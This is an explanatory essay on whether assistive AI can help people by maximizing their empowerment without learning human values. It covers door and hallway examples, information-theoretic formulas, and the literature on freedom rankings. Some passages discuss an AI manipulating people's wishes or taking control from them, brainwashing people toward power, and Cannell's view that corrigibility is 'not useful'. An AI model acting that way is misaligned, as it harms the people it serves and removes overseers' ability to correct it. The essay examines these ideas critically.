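# Whether helping people by increasing their options avoids the need to specify human values

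## Two ways to help someone whose goal is unknown

An assistive agent is a robot or program that acts to make it easier for a person to do what they want, such as a wheelchair that steers around obstacles or a program that steadies a drone while somebody flies it. The designer rarely knows in advance what each user will want. Most researchers have dealt with this by building machines that infer the user's goal from the user's behaviour. Others have proposed that the machine increase the user's control over what happens next, which they call empowerment, without trying to infer the goal. Their proposal bears on an old worry in artificial intelligence that nobody can describe human values completely enough for a powerful machine to act on them. If a machine can help people just by giving them more options, it may not need such a description.

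### Four doors

A drawing in *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) shows the two approaches side by side. A robot operates four doors, A to D, and a person in front of them wants to reach the room behind C. Door A is too small for the person, and D leads to the same place as C. On one side, the robot wrongly guesses that the person's goal is behind B and opens that door. On the other, it opens B and C without guessing the goal.

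The terms for describing scenes like this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which here means where the person is and which doors are open. An *action* is something the person or the robot can do, such as walking up to B or opening C. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state. A *reward* is a number attached to what happens, which for this person might be 1 for reaching the room behind C and 0 for anything else. In a task with many steps, a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

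If the robot had the person's reward function, it would open C and be done.

### Working out the goal

In goal inference the robot keeps a list of goals that the person might have, puts a weight on each, and shifts the weights as the person acts. The starting weights are the goal prior. To shift them the robot needs a human model, meaning a set of assumptions about what a person with a given goal would do. The usual model makes people Boltzmann-rational: they choose better actions more often, but not always. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use this form of it:

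$$P(a \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the goal, Q is the reward the person can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. When β is large, the person almost always picks a best action.

Suppose, with invented numbers for the doors example, that B is to the person's left and C to the right, and that the robot considers only those two goals and starts with equal weights. A step towards the door the person wants has a value of 1, and a step away from it has a value of 0. With β = 2, someone who wants B steps left with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, and someone who wants C does so with probability 0.12. The person wants C but steps left twice to get round a wet patch on the floor. By Bayes' rule the odds on B become e⁴ to 1, so the robot is 98% sure of the wrong door.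 With β = 0.5, the same two steps would have left it only 73% sure.

Goal inference is part of value learning, which means inferring what a person wants from their behaviour or feedback so that a machine can act on it. The machine may infer a destination, as here, or a reward function that ranks every outcome. Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring a reward function from behaviour.

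Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built a formal model, now called an assistance game, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both of their actions and a parameter θ. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. If the robot learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch the coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. An earlier model by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, also had an assistant watching someone with a hidden goal, but it treated that person as part of the environment, whereas in an assistance game the person is a player who can choose to teach the robot.

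A person can benefit from teaching a robot their preferences even when they must give up something to do it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Someone with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples and, working alone, would make two of them. A robot that began by treating every θ as equally likely would infer that θ is below one half, with an average of 0.25, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. The person therefore does better to make one of each, at a loss of 0.02, provided the robot interprets this as a sign of near-indifference.

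In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated assistance games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. They give efficient learning algorithms for both the assistant and the person.

### How the robot comes to open the wrong door

In the wet floor example, the robot had a wrong model of the human and mistook a detour for a preference. People also depart from the Boltzmann formula in systematic ways. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person on a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person looks at most four steps ahead, so they notice only the bottom reward and walk to it. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality can explain this choice only by concluding that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, which may be quite false.

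The harm from such errors depends on their form. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that if actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations, some human behaviour arbitrarily close to the assumed model makes the inferred reward badly wrong. Their construction is contrived, since it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the points the robot observed. They also proved that under a smoothness condition (roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again), the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the average divergence between the true and the assumed behaviour. Under that condition, a better human model guarantees a tighter bound on the error. They do not bound the resulting loss in what the robot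 achieves, and they note that in some environments a small error in the reward causes a large loss.

A wrong list of candidate goals causes a different kind of error, one that more observation may not fix. The weights on the list always add up to one, so if the room behind C is missing, the robot will grow confident about some other room. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) observed that a robot of this kind compares its hypotheses with one another but never checks whether any of them is right. In their example, a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot does not represent distance from people, but it does track its distance from the table, which the push happened to change, so it learns to move closer to the table.

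Bobu and colleagues also proposed a fix. Someone who wanted the arm nearer the table would push it straight down, so a sideways push that barely lowers the arm is probably about something else, and the robot should learn little from it. In recordings of 12 people correcting a robot arm, pushes about things in the robot's model were significantly more efficient by this measure than pushes about things outside it. The fix lets a robot detect that its model is incomplete, but not identify what is missing.

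A lopsided prior over goals can make a robot fail even when the right goal is on its list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a case in which a person and a robot take turns stacking blocks into one of two shapes. One of the person's two possible moves suits both shapes, and the other suits only the unwanted shape. If the robot starts with a probability of 25% on the wanted shape, the person's best move raises it only to 40%, however rational the robot takes the person to be. Whenever the starting probability is below one third, the robot completes the wrong shape whatever the person does. They propose a robot that reads the person's moves as deliberate signals, and they describe the resulting strategy as maximally empowering for the person. So researchers who work on goal inference also care about the person's control. They provide it by making the robot more responsive to what the person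 tries to communicate, while Du and colleagues put control into the objective itself.

### Measuring control

Empowerment was first proposed as something an agent would seek for itself. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one general utility function to replace those that designers write separately for each system and task. They summarized the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." One of their examples was the board game Othello, in which a player should, other things being equal, try to have more moves available.

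Counting actions is not enough to measure this, because different actions can have the same result, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, point out in another paper of that year. They turned to information theory, which describes a sender who puts a signal X into a channel and a receiver who gets a signal Y out. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, that Y reveals about X on average:

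$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p(y\mid x')}$$

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The term p(y | x) describes the channel, and p(x) describes how often the sender uses each signal. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of p(x) could produce. To get empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues let the agent's actions be the signal and the world be the channel:

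$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

A is an action, or a sequence of them, and S′ is what results. (In Klyubin and colleagues S′ is the reading of the agent's own sensor, so that control which the agent cannot perceive counts for nothing. Du and colleagues use the state of the world.)

Suppose all four doors are open, the person fits through each of them, and each leads to a different room. You can then tell which door the person took from the room they end up in. If the person takes each door a quarter of the time, the mutual information between door and room is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. No other set of frequencies gives more, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits.

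Now let C and D lead to the same room. If the person still takes each door a quarter of the time, the rooms come up with frequencies of ¼, ¼ and ½, which gives 1.5 bits. That is not the maximum. The person can spread the choices so that each *room* comes up a third of the time, and the mutual information is then log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. This is the capacity, and it has nothing to do with the person's habits. Someone who walks to B every single time produces a mutual information of zero and still has an empowerment of 1.58 bits, because capacity concerns what a person could do. (*Effective empowerment*, which *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) puts in its place, is the same mutual information computed for the way the person actually behaves.)

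When the starting state and the actions fully determine the outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives a short proof and credits the formula to Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013). Since the actions leave no uncertainty about the outcome, the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Choosing one action sequence for each reachable state and using them all equally often attains that limit. On an open grid where an agent can stay put or step to one of four neighbouring cells, Klyubin and colleagues get log₂ 5 (about 2.32 bits) for one step and log₂ 13 (about 3.70 bits) for two.

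When chance does affect the outcome, unreliable options count for less. If two doors lead to two different rooms, and a fault swaps the rooms one time in ten, the person can still reach either room, but the capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.53.

### What the robot then maximizes

Du and colleagues drew a layout with a small door and a duplicate, and the shortcut handles both. We assume that the person tries one door once, and we define the state as where they end up. Trying a shut door, or door A, leaves them in the corridor.

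| Doors the robot opens | Places the person can end up | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | corridor | 0 bits |
| B | corridor, room B | 1 bit |
| C and D | corridor, room C | 1 bit |
| B and C | corridor, room B, room C | 1.58 bits |
| all four | corridor, room B, room C | 1.58 bits |

Du and colleagues use the drawing to point out that opening everything gains the person nothing over opening B and C. Whether the person wants B or C, they can get there.

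Empowerment alone does not tell the robot to stop at two doors, since the last two rows tie. In Du and colleagues it is one term of a larger reward:

$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\cdot\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

The assistant's state is s_a and the person's is s_h. R_original covers whatever the assistant should be rewarded for apart from this person's goal, such as not bumping into things. The designer sets the weight c_emp, which is zero or more. The assistant learns a policy that maximizes the discounted sum of this reward over time.

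In a version with a single decision, each door the robot opens subtracts 0.2 from its score (again an invented number). With c_emp = 1, opening B and C scores 1.58 − 0.4 = 1.18, opening one useful door scores 0.8, and opening all four doors scores 0.78, so the robot opens B and C. With c_emp = 0.3, opening a single useful door scores highest, at 0.1, and the robot has no reason to prefer C to B. With c_emp = 0.1, opening any door would lower the score, so the robot opens none and the person stays in the corridor.

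Du and colleagues recommend this method when goals are hard to infer or when helping towards the wrong goal is too risky. Goal inference did better in their own tests when the list of goals was short and correct.

### What "avoiding human values" could mean

Du and colleagues write that their agents can learn to help "without any information or prior assumptions about the human's goals". A statement like that can be read as a strong claim or a much weaker one.

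The most modest claim is that the assistant does not infer the goal of the particular person it is helping. The door robot meets this standard. It would open the same two doors for someone heading to B, and it forms no estimate of what the person wants, whatever they do on the way. This kind of help is goal-agnostic assistance. It still depends on knowing something about the person, for instance that they do not fit through A.

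Saying that the approach assumes no weighting of people's possible goals is a bigger claim. Suppose the robot can open only one door, and nine in ten people who come down this corridor want the room behind C. Opening B and opening C both give 1 bit, so a robot that considers only bits will satisfy nine people in ten or one in ten, depending on how it breaks the tie. The formula for capacity contains no prior over goals, but an argument that more bits leave people better off may well need one. The proof in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that connects effective empowerment to people's average reward assumes that their possible reward functions are uniformly distributed.

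The most ambitious claim is that writing the objective involves no ethical choice. Klyubin and colleagues say that their measure does not depend on the task, or on the "meaning" of actions and states, and this is true of the capacity formula. But the door robot also needed somebody to set c_emp, and the choice between 1 and 0.1 determined whether the person got out of the corridor. Somebody also chose to count rooms and to look one move ahead. If there had been a second person in the corridor who wanted the doors kept shut, somebody would also have had to decide whose control the robot should increase.

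## The case that empowerment makes value learning unnecessary

A robot with a wrong model of how a person makes decisions can mistake a detour for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a robot cannot learn both the model and the person's preferences from observation alone, however long it watches. This result gives supporters of empowerment a strong reason to look for a way to help people without learning their values, although Armstrong and Mindermann drew a different conclusion.

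### One poker hand and two opposite wishes

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat it, so she is very likely to win, but Bob has been playing as if he had that pair. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and went by the odds. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him with a big win, and called because his confidence convinced her that he had the better hand. Either wish would explain the call, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

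Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, skill and bias. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). Even if the observer knows what the person would do in every state, this behaviour can't rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that turns it into π. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always output π. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that Bayes' rule doesn't help either, because no data can change the relative odds of two explanations that make identical predictions.

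An observer might hope to dismiss such planners as contrived and keep the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By that standard, these three accounts of Alice are among the simplest there are:

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (every action is worth 0) | She follows π whatever she wants |
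| To do exactly what she does (worth 1, anything else 0) | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not to do what she does (worth −1, anything else 0) | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

A program for any of these is a program for π with a line or two added. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because running it has to produce π. A sensible account of Alice is probably longer, since it must include facts such as how far an irrelevant number sways what she would pay for chocolate, and why it sways her less over wine. (Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last part as a conjecture. The rest assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character.)

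Reversing an explanation also adds almost no complexity. If a planner p and a reward function R explain what somebody does, so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, because the two minus signs cancel. An observer who chooses explanations by simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

People do work out what other people want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest. So the result shows that somebody has to supply some assumptions by hand, for instance by using the Boltzmann formula, but it does not refute value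 learning.

Empowerment looks attractive by comparison because it requires neither the person's planner p nor their reward function R. Channel capacity does not depend on the person's behaviour at all, and effective empowerment uses only their policy π, which is the same under all the rival explanations. Ambiguity about p and R therefore affects neither measure.

The ambiguity returns when someone claims that higher empowerment is good for the person. Suppose the corridor is worth 0 to someone, room B is worth 1 and room C is worth 3. With only B open, they go to B. If the robot opens C as well, they go to C and gain 2. The same behaviour also fits a person for whom B is worth −1 and C is worth −3, and who always picks the worst option available, but opening C leaves that person 2 worse off. Empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.58 in both cases. Calling this help requires assuming that people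 mostly use their options to their own benefit, which is a normative assumption too, but a far smaller one than a reward function.

### Wishes that change, and machines that change them

Even a correct inference about people's values may not stay correct. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which people reported different values depending on the order of the questions. A machine can also cause such a shift by acting on its inferences. For example, a system might show people manipulative advertisements, record their purchases, and infer that they really like the product.

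Their appendix describes how a machine could adopt this as a policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person's present wishes would yield 10 if the machine left them alone. The machine could instead implant a wish that is easy to satisfy. Satisfying it is worth 60 if it counts as what the person really wants, but 5 by the person's present wishes. If the machine assigns a 10% probability to the implanted wish being genuine, implanting it scores 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5. This is more than 10, so the machine implants the wish. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if the person makes mistakes, a machine would serve that person's preferences better by taking control away from them.

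An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment gains nothing by changing the person's wishes to ones that are easier to satisfy, because its objective doesn't include those wishes. It would also score lower on that objective if it took over the person's decisions, because outcomes would then depend less on what the person does.

### Replacing a rule about harm

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story, tell a robot not to harm people or let them come to harm, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, point out that a robot cannot follow the first law without a definition of "harm", which lawyers still argue about. They propose using empowerment instead, which the robot can compute from how the world responds to actions. A dead person can influence nothing and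 so has zero empowerment, and an injured or trapped person usually has less than before. A robot that keeps a person's empowerment high will therefore tend to protect them from death, injury and entrapment without needing a concept of harm. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) describes this as a bottom-up path, in contrast to top-down attempts to define how machines should behave.

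In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam stops a person from crossing a room, but a robot can safely block the beam with its body. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is lower when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. Blocking the beam doesn't increase empowerment when the person is too far away to reach it. Nobody told the robot that the person wanted to cross or that it should keep out of the person's way, although the simulation did have to specify that the laser stops people.

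For obedience, Salge and Polani measure the capacity from the person's actions to the *robot's* sensors. A robot that keeps this capacity high stays where the person can affect it. The capacity also rises if the robot reacts consistently to the person, who can then learn to direct it by gestures. For self-protection, they use the robot's own empowerment. They suspect that a robot looking far enough ahead would need only the person's empowerment, since a broken or unresponsive robot is of little use to anyone later.

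Until then, somebody must weigh the three quantities against one another. Salge and Polani expect a bit of the person's own empowerment to be worth more than a bit of influence over the robot, but they reject a strict ranking, because the robot can nearly always find a tiny gain in the top-ranked quantity and would never get to the others. They discuss a computer game by Guckelsberger and colleagues in which a companion character, driven by a weighted sum of such measures, first saved itself, letting the player take minor damage, and then removed the threat to the player. Asimov's ordering forbids this, but Salge and Polani defend it because a player may well accept minor damage to keep a companion.

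In the same game, the companion's model treated every action of the player as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so the companion kept out of the player's line of fire and tended to avoid the player altogether. The designers made it less inclined to flee by having it assume that the player would not kill it, which reintroduced an assumption about the player's intentions.

Empowerment also covers only part of what people mean by harm. For example, pain does not change a person's empowerment if they can still do everything they could do before. Salge and Polani say that their measures are not a complete account of ethical behaviour, and that a robot still needs a way to recognize people, a model of what people can do and perceive, and a choice of how far to look ahead. They claim that a robot can be useful and fairly safe without working out what a particular person wants or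 what human words mean, but they do not claim that its design is free of ethical choices.

### Clearing the hallway or carrying the person

Du and colleagues also make an argument about who does the work, using the example of someone who wants to walk down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could move the objects, which leaves the person as "the main actor", or it could carry the person to the other end. The robot must know where the person wants to go to carry them there, but it can clear the hallway without knowing this. Du and colleagues hope that help like clearing the hallway will add to people's abilities, whereas other machines would replace people.

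Suppose there are three rooms on each side of the blockage and the person has time to reach any room that is open to them. At the start they can reach three rooms, so their empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the robot carries them across and leaves the objects where they are, they can reach only the other three rooms, so their empowerment is still 1.58 bits. If the robot clears the hallway, they can reach all six rooms and their empowerment rises to 2.58 bits, so the robot prefers to clear it.

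But suppose the robot would carry the person in either direction whenever they asked. They could again reach all six rooms, so the objective scores this the same as a clear hallway. Empowerment rewards the robot for making outcomes depend on the person's choices, whether the person or the robot does the walking. Treating the two as equal is surely right for someone who cannot walk. But the formula leaves out some of what "main actor" suggests, such as keeping up a skill or the satisfaction of doing something oneself. Du and colleagues say that either kind of help may suit a given context.

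Their evidence that people feel more in charge is weak. Twenty people flew a simulated moon lander with two copilot programs, only one of which had an empowerment term in its reward. On whether they had sufficient control, participants gave that copilot an average of 4.7 out of 7 and the other 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggested that the empowerment copilot steadied the craft but reduced their sideways control.

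Du and colleagues do without goal inference, and their phrase "prior assumptions" suggests that their method does not need to weight goals either. They do not claim to have removed the ethical choices, and they leave it to philosophers and social scientists to work out how much autonomy different people need.

### Cannell's argument, step by step

The boldest version of the position comes from Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He is writing about artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as capable as people across the board, and his conclusion is that such a machine "does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values". His argument runs roughly like this:

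1. Over a long enough period, plans for almost any goal start by gaining knowledge, wealth, health and influence. (The usual name for this is *instrumental convergence*.)
2. Some approximate measure of its own empowerment will therefore be useful to a general AI as a motive.
3. To plan at all, the AI will need a model of the world that includes itself and other agents.
4. Its builders could then make it altruistic by applying the measure to other agents' futures in place of its own.
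5. Since almost any goal benefits from empowerment, the people it helps will get what is best for their long-term goals, whatever those are.

In the comments, Cannell states the convergence claim as a limit:

$$\lim_{\beta\to1} f\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t P(w_t)\Big)\approx f\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t V(w_t)\Big)$$

Here w_t is the state of the world at time t, V is what the person really values, P measures their power, f turns an objective into a plan, and β is the discount factor (not the rationality parameter of the Boltzmann formula). As β approaches 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as today, the plan for increasing the person's power and the plan for satisfying their values are supposed to coincide. Cannell cites theorems for this claim but does not derive it, and he limits it to "a wide class" of value functions. He concedes that it does not cover short-term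 aims, for which he would use learned values.

Cannell also argues for this claim from our ignorance of future values. People's values drift, and any error in a model of them compounds, so a forecast of what someone will value in the far future should be spread as evenly as possible over the alternatives. Cannell says that optimizing for such a forecast is equivalent to empowering the person. This works in simple cases. If someone's goal is equally likely to be any one of ten rooms and they can reach k of them, they succeed with probability k/10, which rises and falls with their empowerment, log₂ k.

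The equivalence fails when the assistant has to choose between options with uncertain outcomes. Suppose it can either open four rooms for certain or take a gamble, settled before the person sets off, that is equally likely to open one room or nine. The first option gives the person a 40% chance of success and the second gives 50%. Average empowerment is 2 bits for the first and 1.58 for the second, so an assistant that maximizes it will choose the first, even though the person is less likely to succeed. The argument also still depends on a weighting of goals, because it assumes that all goals have equal weight.

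Cannell also argues that human values mostly come from empowerment, since status, curiosity and fun all tend to increase it. A commenter on the essay said this could mean that people want empowerment and learn that status and fun lead to it. It could also mean that evolution made people want status and fun for their own sake, because those things gave their ancestors more control. Empowering people gives them what they ultimately want only on the first reading. In reply, Cannell favours the second, saying that evolution built in approximations of empowerment and that creatures behave *as if* they were maximizing it.

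Cannell cites simulated agents that use keys, avoid lava and learn to walk with no other reward as evidence that empowerment is a useful motive. He notes that these worlds are simple and that many experiments supply the agent with the rules. The larger gap in the argument is that empowerment could be a useful part of an AI system without being the motive that governs all of it. If developers build general AI another way, it may contain no measure of empowerment for them to redirect. The same commenter doubted that an ordinary learned concept of empowerment would be enough, and asked how one would spend a trillion dollars to maximally empower a pet turtle. Cannell answered that he means an explicit objective, not a concept that the machine learns, so his argument depends on someone choosing to build AI this way.

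A general AI would almost certainly model other agents, but its model might not be good enough to measure their control. Cannell points out that some fairly short sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts every sequence you could type, so a naive calculation would treat that money as already yours. To avoid this error, an AI needs a realistic model of which actions an agent could work out. It needs a model of itself to measure its own empowerment, and a model of human thinking to measure ours. Cannell expects any capable AI to have both, but they require much more information than the layout of a room.

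Cannell says that nearly every technical objection to an AI that empowers people applies equally to one that empowers itself. This is a fair point about whether such an AI could work, but it does not settle who would suffer from its errors. A selfish AI that misjudges its own control will see its plans fail and can correct itself, but if an altruistic AI misjudges our control, we suffer the failure and the AI may have no signal that anything is wrong. Cannell also accepts that the two kinds of AI would behave alike at first, since both would begin by gathering power. Nobody could tell them apart by what they said or did, so he relies on closed simulations and tools for inspecting a model's internals.

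Most of the dispute is about the final inference, that people will get what is best for their goals. Instrumental convergence is a claim about someone who keeps their goals while gaining the means to pursue them. The commenter asked about an AI that brainwashes a person into being hungrier for power, so that they later acquire more of it. That person ends up with more power but no longer has the wishes it was supposed to serve. Cannell replied that an AI so capable would do better to create the wealth itself and hand it over. That is a prediction about which method is more efficient, and the objective still allows brainwashing. Elsewhere he says that the AI would eventually want to change people's minds when their minds limited their empowerment, and that convergence makes such changes likely to be in their long-term interest. But convergence supports this only if the changes leave the person's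 goals intact.

Cannell answers that values will change anyway. He thinks the values that depart most from empowerment are the least likely to last, and that fixing them in a machine could be disastrous. The commenter objected that these same values determine what kind of future people would use their power to make. Both could be right, in which case the question is what sort of change people would accept, and counting options cannot answer that. Cannell says that optimizing only for empowerment "may eventually change us or strip away some of our human values", though not most of them.

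So he goes further than Salge and Polani, claiming that for long-term purposes a machine needs neither the individual's goal nor a detailed picture of what people in general want. He does not claim that the objective is free of ethical choices. He says that whether the AI would empower all of humanity, or animals, or the dead depends on how widely its builders define an agent.

### Un-asking the question

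Other objections to value learning would hold even if it worked. Suppose somebody with a bad cough asks an assistant for cigarettes. The assistant could do as they say, do what it thinks they would want if they were better informed, or do what it thinks is good for them. The last two options replace the person's judgment with the machine's, which is *paternalism* when the machine overrides their will on the grounds that doing so is good for them. Whichever policy the designers choose may also become very hard to change once people depend on the system. In the worst case of this *value lock-in*, the views of a few people would govern everyone who comes later.

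One proposal is to "un-ask" the question of what people value. The machine would widen the range of outcomes that people can bring about, without taking a position on which outcomes are good. This might also lead to a better result in the familiar scenario where a machine gathers power. If it did so only to hand that power to people, they might remain able to choose among many futures.

Only this version of the position tries to remove ethical choices from the objective itself, and it can reduce them but not eliminate them. A machine that protects free choice has to distinguish choices that matter from choices that do not. It also needs a policy on how far one person may restrict another, and on whether people may restrict their own future choices, for example by taking on a crippling debt. With no commitments at all, it would have no reason to do anything. The defensible version therefore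 requires as few commitments as possible.

Empowerment is itself one of those commitments, and a machine could lock it in as firmly as any other. Cannell warns against locking in human values, but he also says that corrigibility, meaning that a machine lets people correct it, is "not useful" if human empowerment is already a sufficient goal. People living with such a machine might be able to change almost everything except its goal.

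## The case that the value judgments move into the definitions

An assistant that ranks situations by the options they contain needs rules for telling options apart and for deciding how much each one adds. The economist Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that nobody can write such rules neutrally. *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* (Garnett, 2015) quotes the core of his argument, which is that any measure of opportunity imposes some structure on the options, and that unless this structure is arbitrary, it rests on assumptions about what people would normally or reasonably want to choose. Sugden was writing about measuring people's freedom, but an assistant that tries to increase people's options faces the same difficulty.

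Suppose a robot can unlock only one wing of a building. One wing has a kitchen and a library, and the other has three flooded cellars. If every room counts as 1, the cellars score higher, 3 to 2. If each cellar counts as half a room, the kitchen and library score higher, 2 to 1.5. A designer who counts all the rooms equally to avoid weighing them has still made the robot choose the cellars.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, mentions a general form of this sum, in which each option *i* in a set *A* has its own weight:

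$$F(A)=\sum_{i\in A}\alpha_i$$

Counting is the case where every weight is 1. When actions fully determine outcomes, empowerment is the logarithm of that count, so it puts the two wings in the same order. (The rule for telling options apart matters too, since a partition could turn one cellar into two, but the weights are enough to make the argument.)

### How three axioms lead to counting

Economists often justify a ranking by writing down conditions that it ought to satisfy, called axioms, and working out which rankings satisfy them all. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, did this for menus, meaning sets of options from which a person picks one. In plain words, their axioms are:

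- Two menus with one option each offer the same freedom, whatever the options are.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option that both contain, does not change how they compare.

They proved that only one ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks menus by their number of options. (They assume that the ranking is transitive: if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C.)

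Comparing {kitchen, library} with {cellar, attic} shows why. The kitchen alone ties with the cellar alone, because neither menu gives any choice. Adding the library to both gives a tie between {kitchen, library} and {cellar, library}. The library alone also ties with the attic alone, and adding the cellar to both gives a tie between {cellar, library} and {cellar, attic}. The two original menus both tie with {cellar, library}, so they tie with each other. Swapping options one at a time in this way shows that any two menus of the same size tie.

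The comparison of menus of different sizes starts from the fact that {kitchen, library} offers more freedom than {kitchen}. Adding the same options to both menus preserves the difference, so adding an option always increases freedom. A menu of four therefore offers more freedom than any three of its own options. Those three tie with every other menu of three, so the menu of four offers more freedom than any menu of three.

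Foster tested how much each axiom contributes. If a second option may add nothing, only one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus tie. If the axiom about adding and removing options is also limited to adding them, the possible rankings are those that count options up to some cap and ignore the rest. None of these rankings distinguishes a kitchen from a cellar. Foster traces this to the axiom that all one-option menus tie. That axiom implies that someone who can go only to the kitchen is exactly as free as someone who can go only to the cellar, which is a judgment even though it may look like a refusal to make one.

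Pattanaik and Xu call counting options "naive" and do not recommend it. Garnett reports their observation that a blue car and a train seem to offer more choice than a blue car and a red car.

Empowerment also does not depend on what the options are. Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so swapping the kitchen and the cellar in the robot's model leaves the number of bits unchanged, even when chance affects where the person ends up. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace channel capacity with a measure of how well a person could attain a wide range of possible goals. They explicitly state the same property as an axiom called neutrality, which says that a person's power depends on how attainable the goals are, but not on which goals they are. Under their formula, too, someone who can attain any one of *k* goals with certainty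 has log₂ *k* bits of power.

### Three good rooms and three bad ones

The economist Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom without asking what the options are worth. He thought it "absurd to dissociate the extent of our freedom from our preferences" (quoted in Garnett). In an example that Foster bases on Sen's *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990), one menu has three options that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another has three that are "bad", "awful" and "dismal". Each menu gives log₂ 3 bits, about 1.58. A robot that considers only bits would be indifferent between unlocking a kitchen, a library and a workshop and unlocking three flooded cellars. If there were a fourth flooded cellar, the cellars would offer 2 bits and the robot would unlock them instead.

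The obvious remedy is to value each set of options by the one the person likes best. But then the assistant has to know what the person wants, and the other options stop mattering. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, pointed out that economists normally value a shopper's budget this way. If the shopper could no longer buy anything except what they were already going to buy, an economist would normally count them as no worse off. A robot that followed this rule could lock every room except the kitchen if it knew the person liked the kitchen best.

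Other measures use a list of preferences that the person *might* have. *Adaptive Preferences, Self-Expression and Preference-Based Freedom Rankings* credits Sen with starting the work on ranking freedom by preferences. In Foster's version, called *effective freedom*, menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if A's best option is at least as good as B's under every preference on the list. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose only option is civil engineering. Offering her teaching as well adds to her freedom if at least one preference on her list ranks teaching above engineering, and adds nothing otherwise.

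Foster also turns this into a score. A menu's score is the number of options, out of all those in the model, that it can match or better whichever preference on the list turns out to be the right one. Take the six rooms above, and a list containing every ordering that puts the three good rooms above the three cellars:

| Unlocked rooms | Number of rooms | Foster's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| three cellars | 3 | 3 |
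| kitchen | 1 | 4 |
| kitchen and library | 2 | 5 |
| kitchen, library and workshop | 3 | 6 |

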